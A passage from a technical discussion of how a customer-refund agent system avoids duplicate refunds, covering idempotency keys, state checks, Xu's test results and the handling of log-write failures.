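| Failed check | The agent tells the customer that the refund is unconfirmed, the client blocks further refunds for the order, and a person takes over | Make the bank's records unavailable just after the refund |

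Keys expire, so a client that resumes late has to look up the refund first. Some services add a second safeguard by accepting a change only if the record is still in the expected state. In Xu's tests with lost or late responses, the simpler systems repeated every unguarded action, but the target rejected the repeat in all 34 runs with this check. The check stops a repeated full refund because the first refund moves the order from "paid" to "refunded", but it doesn't stop a repeated partial refund, because the order still has money left to return.

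The reviewer should also ask what happens if the client can't write to its log. Xu's full system did not mark an action as complete without a saved record, so it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when writing the record failed. For refunds, leaving actions unresolved is probably the right choice, provided somebody is responsible for clearing the backlog.
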